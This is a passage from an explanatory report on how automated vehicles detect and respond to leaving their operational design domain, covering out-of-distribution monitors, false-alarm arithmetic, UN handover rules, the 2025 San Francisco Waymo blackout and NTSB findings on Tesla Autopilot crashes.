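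Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When GPT-4o received one long list of concepts, it named the right one for 40% of the photographs. With the best prompt, which divided the list among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and told each to reason step by step, it was right for 73%. Another prompt told the model to identify the type of street first and then consider only concepts that fit such a street. Accuracy with this prompt was 22%, probably because an early mistake ruled out the right answer. With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-4o, while the smaller Molmo-72B named the right concept for 45% of the photographs.

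The photographs show each condition clearly and mostly in daylight, so the same models would probably do worse on a moving car at night. The models date from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer ones may do better. The test also could not measure false alarms, because each photograph had only one label even if it showed several concepts. Ünal and colleagues measured false alarms on a second set of street images with fuller labels and coarser categories. On that set, 18% of the elements GPT-4o reported were wrong, as were 29% of those Gemini reported. They conclude that 73% is too low for a car to rely on, and suggest using the models to audit routes in advance, when a person can correct mistakes.

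### Measuring how unusual an image is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor calculates a score for how unfamiliar the input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, without needing to identify the condition. There are many such scores, and three common ones show how they work.

The simplest uses the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects produces a raw score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax turns these into shares that add up to one:

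p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k).

The sum runs over all classes *k*. If the raw scores are 5 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the share for "car" is 94%. If they are 2, 1.8 and 1.5, it is only 41%. The monitor takes the largest share as the confidence and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the network on familiar images that it did not train on, and picks a value that the confidence exceeds on, say, 95% of them. This can fail because softmax only compares the classes with each other. A horse may get a confidence of 94% as a "car" because it resembles a truck or a bus even less.

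A distance in feature space avoids this problem. Before a network names an object, it condenses the image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar objects tend to get similar lists. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use them as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features *f(x)* of each image *x*.
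2. Average the features within each class *c* to get a typical point, *μ_c*.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the features vary around these averages, and how they vary together.
4. For a new image, calculate the distance to every average and keep the smallest.

The squared distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

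The matrix *Σ*⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it is 2 units away on only the second feature instead, the squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, so the image is much more unusual.

*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) sets the threshold by converting the distance into a p-value, the share of familiar images at least as far away. If the alarm is set to go off at p-values below 0.05, 5% of familiar images trigger false alarms. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. A method in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) drops this assumption and measures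 the distance to the nearest training examples.

Lee and colleagues compared scores for detecting unfamiliar images by showing house numbers to a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the confidence score detected only 32% of the house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance detected 55%, and 96% after the researchers slightly adjusted each image and combined distances from several layers of the network. However, a road in unusual light is a subtler change than going from animals to house numbers.

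The third score is a reconstruction error. The developer trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Because it practises only on development images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the *n* original pixel values *x_i* and the rebuilt ones *x̂_i*:

e(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)².

The developer might set the threshold at the error that only 1% of familiar images exceed. But an autoencoder may rebuild a plain image, such as one of dense fog, quite well because there is little detail to get wrong. It can also react to changes that don't affect driving. *MarMot* (2023) reports that several monitors on a small driving robot, including an autoencoder, raised alarms at altered images that did not make the robot drive badly.

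In each case the developer sets the threshold with familiar data, and so controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. The miss rate depends on which unfamiliar scenes the car will encounter, and nobody has a representative sample of those. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound on missed failures by calibrating the threshold on recorded runs, but the bound weakens as later runs differ from the recorded ones. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural OOD detectors from its method because a learned detector would itself need an ODD.

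### Why most alarms are false

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable targets for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. But a detector that meets a seemingly strict target can still raise alarms that are nearly always wrong.

Suppose a car spends 1 minute in 1,000 outside its ODD. Its monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes, and in 5% of the minutes inside the ODD. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, the results are:

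| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. In general, if *π* is the share of time outside the ODD, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Catching more exits from the ODD would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the monitor caught every exit, only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. The share of correct alarms also depends heavily on where the car drives. Where 1 minute in 20 is outside the ODD, half of the original monitor's alarms would be correct, even with its 5% false alarm rate.

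An alarm in the first example is still informative, since it raises the probability of an exit from 0.1% to 1.9%. That might justify driving a little more slowly, but not stopping in traffic, especially as the car would get about three false alarms an hour.

Researchers who count false alarms per unit of driving time have found similar problems with related monitors. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path leads to a collision. The monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planning software, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The 50 minutes of driving data were too few to test a more practical rate, such as one per hour. By the 3/n rule, it would take three hours of driving without a false alarm to show with 95%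 confidence that the rate is at most one per hour.

*BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when a human driver and an automated system will hand control to each other. With one false alarm per hour, the best models predicted 2% to 28% of handovers, depending on the task.

### Combining readings over time

A monitor can take several readings before it raises an alarm. Suppose it takes three readings each minute, with independent errors and the same error rates as before. If it raises an alarm only when all three indicate an exit, the false alarm rate drops to 0.05³, or about 0.01%, and the detection rate to 0.95³, or 86%. About 87% of the alarms are then correct. If two of the three readings are enough, the monitor detects more than 99% of exits, but only 12% of its alarms are correct.

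Readings a few seconds apart are rarely independent, though. Suppose half of the false alarms have a cause that lasts the whole minute, such as low sun or dirt on a lens. Then in 2.5% of ordinary minutes, every reading will indicate an exit, however many the monitor takes. If all three readings must indicate an exit to raise an alarm, only about 3% of alarms will be correct, and further readings can't raise this above 4%. Misses can persist too. A network that labels calm floodwater as wet asphalt in one frame will probably do so in the next. A different type of sensor may help more than another frame from the same camera, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

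A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres during a ten-second wait, which may be too far if there is water ahead.

*LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for dangerous situations during 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. The monitor raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames, and adding a filter with hysteresis reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Routine simulated traffic probably contains few of the lasting disturbances that would defeat such a filter, so more testing is needed.

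*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes a monitor that keeps a running score, which grows as evidence of a shift accumulates, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. On images from a flight simulator, it detected every type of shift in the test and gave no false alarms. But each type was tested in 100 trials, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per trial.

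### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested attribute and OOD monitors together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They also added a third monitor, because they think an OOD monitor should examine only the input. An unusual pattern inside the network may mean that the image is unfamiliar, or that the network has misread a familiar one. They therefore classify monitors of a network's features or outputs, including the Mahalanobis score, separately as out-of-model-scope monitors.

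The attribute monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal approach. The OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, visual complexity) of each image, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor recorded the network's internal values during correct detections in training, drew boxes around those values, and rejected detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

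The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images, by missing the runway, placing it inaccurately, or reporting one that was not there. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
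|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Attribute | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they reject nearly half of the errors, but the monitors also reject 39% of the correct results. An image that passes all three is therefore only slightly more reliable than an unchecked one. The attribute and OOD monitors are barely better than rejecting images at random. The researchers chose simple methods to illustrate the categories, so better monitors may do more. But they too conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

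The OOD monitor did much better in a second experiment, which used images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected all of them. But under moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

The attribute monitor could not detect any of these changes because the aircraft's position and angle stayed the same. The written ODD excludes fog, but the dataset had no weather information, so the monitor could check only part of the ODD.

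### When the limits and the data disagree

A scene inside the ODD can be unlike the development data, as with the rare traffic sign. Suppose that, on a dry street in daylight, one of the port-city taxis follows a truck carrying a stack of traffic lights. The ODD allows trucks, the street and the weather, so the attribute monitor does not react. An OOD monitor might react, but its reaction would not show whether the network was about to make a mistake.

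A scene outside the ODD can also look ordinary, like the street just past the geofence or a bridge covered in clear ice. Such scenes can be harder to detect if the training data includes images from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that 64% of their 12,212 training images were inside the ODD they had adopted, and removed the rest before training. An out-of-distribution monitor trained on the full set would have learned to treat approaches outside the ODD as normal.

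Even a perfect OOD monitor would not catch every error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a monitor by using the true labels of which images were familiar and which were unfamiliar. They tested it on two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, altered photographs or deliberate attacks. With new kinds of object, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share with altered photographs and attacks.

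A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar inputs would also reject many correct answers. In one example, the researchers brightened photographs until a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. If those photographs count as unfamiliar, the monitor rejects all of them, even though the network is right about four in five. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue for judging monitors by whether they reject wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same test. That test is a better measure of safety for a single network, but it doesn't replace the attribute monitor, because a network may correctly identify every car on an icy bridge when the vehicle's tyres have too little grip for it to stop.

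### Adding the causes of risk

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines ODD attributes and uncertainty about the network in one estimate. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes in a fault tree. The causes lead to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, lighting and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them. To measure the object detector's uncertainty, the method runs it several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the results vary. When the car detects rain, the software updates the probability that the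 detector is working safely:

P(safe | rain) = P(safe and rain) / P(rain).

This approach has two advantages over a simple alarm. It includes base rates from the start, and it can treat rain at low speed differently from rain at high speed. But the result is reliable only if the probabilities in the network are accurate. In a driving simulator with changing weather, the approach produced a confidence value, but the study does not report how often it detects danger or gives false alarms.

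The researchers also used simulations to learn new ODD limits automatically, but someone should check these limits, because two of the published rules conflict. With the same lighting, fog and sun conditions, one rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if rainfall is below a certain level.

### Failing to detect and failing to respond

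A car that drives into floodwater may have failed to detect the water, or may have detected it and responded wrongly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates these possibilities in a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between depots. The developer must show that the truck classifies the conditions correctly, that it declares an exit when they break a limit, and that the declaration leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. For a flooded underpass, the failures might look like this:

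| Failure | What happens at the underpass | What the developer needs to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | The network labels the water as wet asphalt | Sensors or training data |
| No exit declared | The car detects deep water, but no rule excludes it | The written limits or the rules that check them |
| Wrong response | The car declares an exit, slows down and drives in | The fallback |

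The crash may look the same in all three cases, so investigators need the car's internal records to tell which one occurred. The flooded car described earlier had already detected the water, so a better camera would not have helped.

Detection failures are harder to count than response failures, because a car keeps no record of a condition it did not detect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking the share of snowfall that a truck misses. Calculating that share requires another source of information about when it was snowing, such as weather stations or people who review the recordings.

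## What the vehicle does when it reaches the limit

A car that detects that it has left its ODD, or expects to leave it, can respond in five ways, listed roughly from least to most disruptive: take another route to avoid the limit, slow down and continue under tighter restrictions, ask a remote assistant for help, hand over to a person in the car, or stop. Few cars have all five options. A driverless taxi, for example, has nobody on board who can take over.

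### Avoiding the limit

A company can keep the car away from many limits by refusing a trip or leaving a road out of the route. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* presents four generic strategies for keeping a system within its ODD.

Routing suits hazards with a known location, and it works even if the car would not recognise the hazard. But it can rule out far more road than the hazard occupies. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the California DMV's order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Staying off every freeway avoids those zones, but the company also loses all the freeway miles without construction. Routing also cannot avoid a hazard that begins where the car already is, such as a sudden downpour.

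### Continuing under tighter limits

Slowing down is sometimes enough to bring a car back inside its ODD, as with the port-city taxi that met heavier rain. A fault in the car can also make a lower speed necessary. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018), Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed that the software shrink the ODD during the trip to match what the car can still do. The smaller set of conditions is called a *restricted operational domain*. The car continues if current conditions fit within it; otherwise, it has to change something or perform a fallback.

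Weak brakes are a simple example. Leaving aside reaction time, a car that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant deceleration *a* stops within

d = v² / 2a.

If a fault halves the car's braking deceleration, the car can still stop within its usual distance by dividing its speed by √2. A taxi limited to 50 km/h would then be limited to about 35 km/h. A failed camera might instead rule out driving at night, which would force the car to stop if it were dark but have little effect during the day.

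Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. This is evidence that software can apply such limits, but a developer still has to justify them. Ten components that can each work or fail give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and every combination in which the car may continue needs its own argument. The method also depends on the car detecting the fault, so a car that does not detect its blurred lens keeps its full ODD.

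### Asking a remote assistant

A remote assistant can settle a question that the software cannot, such as whether an object in the lane is an empty bag. But driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure and then ask for help, according to Koopman in Fortune (2025). The car may therefore be standing in traffic while it waits. The wait is short if the mobile connection works and an assistant is free.

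### Handing over in ten seconds

A Level 3 car can hand control to the person in the driver's seat. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out how this must happen in cars with automated lane keeping. Drivers may use automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The original rules, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A version that raised the limit to 130 km/h followed in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

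The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit where the driver wants to leave, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. Either kind leads to a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over:

1. The system shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and switches off any on-board display the driver was using for something else. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop.
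2. Within 4 seconds, the system escalates the demand, and a moving car must now include a warning the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car cannot move again without manual input.

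After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

In the ten seconds before the manoeuvre may normally begin, a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and 361 m at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² adds 35 m at the lower speed and 163 m at the higher one, so a car that keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins needs about 200 m or 520 m in total.

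For a planned event, the regulation requires the system to demand that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be too late. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a problem 200 m ahead reaches it in 5.5 seconds. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the system to stop for a blocked lane and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. Braking at 5 m/s², the car could stop from that speed in about 130 m.

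A bank of fog or a patch of ice is harder to handle because there may be nothing to collide with. The car may enter it before the driver responds, and the system has to keep control until the driver takes over. A Level 3 system must therefore be able to handle conditions somewhat beyond its declared domain, at least during the handover.

The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver remains available. The system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It must issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second.

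### When stopping is dangerous

The United Nations loosely defines where the vehicle should stop. The system must choose the area that most reduces risk under the circumstances, which can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is in. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it has some chance of reaching the shoulder.

The UN's broader regulation for automated driving systems went to a vote in June 2026 as No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that it requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. For a driverless car, this has to include the risk the car creates by stopping.

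The risk of stopping in a live lane depends on the traffic behind. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 m to stop. If the automated vehicle has stopped 80 m beyond a blind bend, that driver won't see it or its hazard lights in time to stop, and will hit it unless there is room to swerve.

Stopping on a railway crossing can be fatal, even if stopping 10 m further on would be harmless, because a train cannot steer around the car and needs far longer to brake than a road vehicle. A car with a fault should therefore clear the tracks before it stops, even if that means driving a few metres with poor sensor data. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the car enter a crossing only when there is space for it on the far side.

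When water is rising, a stopped car is in more danger the longer it waits. A car that stops at the edge of a flooded underpass may be safe at first but have water at its doors twenty minutes later, while it waits for an assistant or a tow truck. Backing away early would be safer, but the car would then have to keep driving in conditions that its ODD may exclude.

A car that stops in the middle of a junction can block traffic from several directions, including an ambulance, even if its passengers are safe.

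In all four places, the developer has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving a little further, rather than assume that every stop is safe. A car moving at 20 km/h reaches a parking bay 200 m ahead in 36 seconds. Driving cautiously for that long with a weakened system may well be safer than sitting in a live lane for twenty minutes.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

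Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where each car stops and drivers take turns, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they had worked during smaller outages. This time its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

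At 4 p.m., Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that the reported locations were clear. She then wrote that all cars had pulled over or were returning to base. Service resumed the next day.

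At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the city learned that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Jacobs reported at the time, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, that Waymo had just over 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area, so the 1,500 figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more.

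At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests from the cars had also slowed the hotline.

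CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed. If so, adding assistants would not have helped those cars, because the assistants could not have reached them. Waymo mentions only the backlog, and KQED and SFCTA both report that explanation from the hearing. Lost connections may have made things worse, but the evidence better supports the backlog as the main cause.

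Waymo has since sent its fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. It also told the hearing that it had revised its response to power failures, given its hotline staff more training, started sorting problems by urgency and improved staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when its capacity would increase, so the supervisors had little basis for judging whether the changes were large enough.

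Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that the DMV and the CPUC both said they were looking into the outage. At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The accounts of the March hearing mention no finding by either agency. A 2024 state law requires operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

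Waymo's declared domain did not exclude dark traffic lights, so the cars had not legally left their ODD. According to Fortune, Koopman said the cars' software did not appear to have failed either, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo kept its usual scope of operation on a day when its cars needed far more help than usual.

### When a whole fleet needs help at once

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. CBS News reports that about 70 are on duty at any time, but KQED says Waymo employs 70 in total, which would leave fewer on each shift. Either staffing level can be enough when cars run into trouble independently of each other, but a power failure causes trouble for hundreds of them at once.

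Suppose the port-city company has 300 taxis and seven assistants, nearly the same ratio as Waymo. A request takes a minute to answer on average, so the assistants can answer seven per minute. On an ordinary day, each taxi requests help about once an hour, or five requests per minute across the fleet. If requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about ten seconds. The probability that 30 or more arrive in one minute is then less than one in ten trillion, so a manager who plans for independent requests would ignore that possibility.

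Then the traffic lights fail, and each taxi needs confirmation after an average of ten minutes of driving. Now 30 requests arrive per minute, and the queue initially grows by 23 a minute. The growth slows because a waiting taxi sends no new requests. It ends when only 70 taxis are still driving, since

70 taxis × 0.1 requests per minute = 7 requests per minute,

which is all the assistants can answer. The other 230 taxis are standing still. Seven of them have an assistant's attention and 223 are in the queue, so the average wait is 223 / 7, or about 32 minutes.

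The standstill also develops quickly. It reaches half its full extent within about seven minutes and 90% within 23 minutes, so if managers take an hour to decide what to do, most of the fleet will already have stopped.

To keep up with the requests, the company would need about 28 assistants, four times as many as it has. It could instead change the software so that each taxi asks only once every 42 minutes of driving, or take all but 77 taxis off the road. Waymo has used all three methods to some extent, by adding staff, improving its information about outages and pausing service. Changing the software is probably the cheapest, but the cars would then cross more dark junctions without confirmation. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants used to correct the cars, which Waymo has not published.

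The example optimistically assumes that a taxi can drive off as soon as it gets an answer. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, points out that assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Experts disagree about how much to rely on remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said after the outage that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters report republished by the Cyprus Mail. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that less human interference would make the cars safer, CBS News reports. The queue partly supports Riggs's view, since a car that doesn't request help doesn't have to wait for it. But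 a car that stops requesting help without becoming more capable avoids the delay at the risk of a crash, and some backup will be necessary for the cases it cannot resolve.

Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, which could close roads, cut power and overload the mobile network at the same time. Even a much smaller event caused trouble again on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie took the matter to the state. The lesson from December was of limited use here, because a better rule for dark signals or a faster answer from an assistant cannot move a car with an empty battery.

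## Driver-assistance systems whose limits are left to the driver

A robotaxi company normally lets its cars drive in fewer places than its declared domain allows. Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while a human supervises, can work outside the places where the owner's manual says to use them, so the driver has to know where those places are.

Tesla's Autopilot, a well-documented case, combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, examined four Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019, three of which killed the Tesla's driver. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

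### Two crashes with crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, hit a truck that was turning left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The road, US Highway 27A, has four lanes and a median, but vehicles can cross it from side roads.

The manual said Autosteer was for freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. On another page it said "highways and limited-access roads", which a driver could easily take to include Highway 27A. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calls such instructions *soft constraints*, as opposed to the *hard constraints* the software enforces. Autopilot's hard constraints covered the seat belt, the speed and the driver's hands on the wheel.

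The car used satellite positioning and map data to class Highway 27A as a "preferred" road, where it allowed speeds of up to 90 mph despite a speed limit of 65 mph. Earlier in the trip, on an undivided road, it had capped the speed at 5 mph above the limit. Tesla was therefore using road data to limit Autopilot's speed, but not to switch Autopilot off.

The limit on cross traffic reflected a real gap in the system's abilities. Autopilot did not detect the truck, and the car's separate emergency braking was not designed for crossing vehicles. The driver took no action in the last 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time.

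NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers do this. The other five carmakers described what they were doing, while Tesla did not officially respond. NHTSA said it had no plans to develop such a method and would act if it found a defect. Its investigation after the Williston crash, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), covered 43,781 cars and closed in January 2017. According to NTSB, NHTSA found no defect in the design of the crash avoidance systems.

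A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway onto US Highway 441, and a Tesla Model 3 drove under its trailer at 69 mph. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the manual ruled out roads with cross traffic, but the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. This stretch of highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles.

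The driver switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. The 15-second limit for a visual warning in the European rule for lane-keeping systems would also have been too long.

If the software had refused to start Autosteer on Highway 441, the driver would have had to steer. He might still have failed to see the truck, but NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking such limits.

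### A freeway crash that a road limit would not have stopped

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling on the US Highway 101 freeway in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered it into the paved triangle between the main lanes and a left exit ramp. The car accelerated from 63 to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, whose protective cushion had been flattened in an earlier crash. The driver died but would probably have survived if the cushion had been working, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

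The freeway was the kind of road Tesla recommended, with a central divider and no cross traffic. But Tesla also told drivers on screen not to use Autosteer where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", and the markings near the split had faded. A map of approved freeways would have included this stretch unless someone had excluded the interchange.

The car could in principle have detected this limit itself. Autopilot briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines as it steered into the triangle, but did not alert the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. In the last minute, the car detected no hands on the wheel 43% of the time, but when following another car on a divided highway, it waited three minutes, or 3.5 miles at 70 mph, before the first warning.

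### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to drivers

Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

Tesla is partly right about the SAE standard, which does not expect a Level 2 system to monitor its own ODD. But such a system can still have limits. NTSB points out that SAE treats the ODD of Level 2 systems as limited, and Tesla itself had published such limits.

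The four crashes do not disprove Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safe outside its design domain when the driver is attentive, because the driver in each was distracted or inattentive. Tesla and the NTSB disagree about whether drivers stay attentive. The NTSB cites research going back to the 1990s which found that people monitor automation poorly and become complacent when it works reliably for long periods. It concluded that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail", because the misuse was foreseeable.

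The driver also needs to know what the system cannot do. Someone who has driven through a hundred junctions on Autopilot without trouble may reasonably conclude that it can handle junctions, even if no truck has ever pulled out in front of them.

In 2020, NTSB classified Tesla's lack of response to its recommendation as unacceptable. It had already classified NHTSA's reply the same way. NTSB's *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) cites the same crashes and lists recommendations that NHTSA and others had still not acted on.

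### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened another defect investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but acknowledged in its recall filing that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on the driver's attention when the car was off controlled-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose the use of Autosteer. The update did not confine Autosteer to highways, so drivers could still choose to use it on other roads.

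In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because cars with the update had continued to crash. NHTSA was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which made that part closer to a soft constraint than a hard one.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

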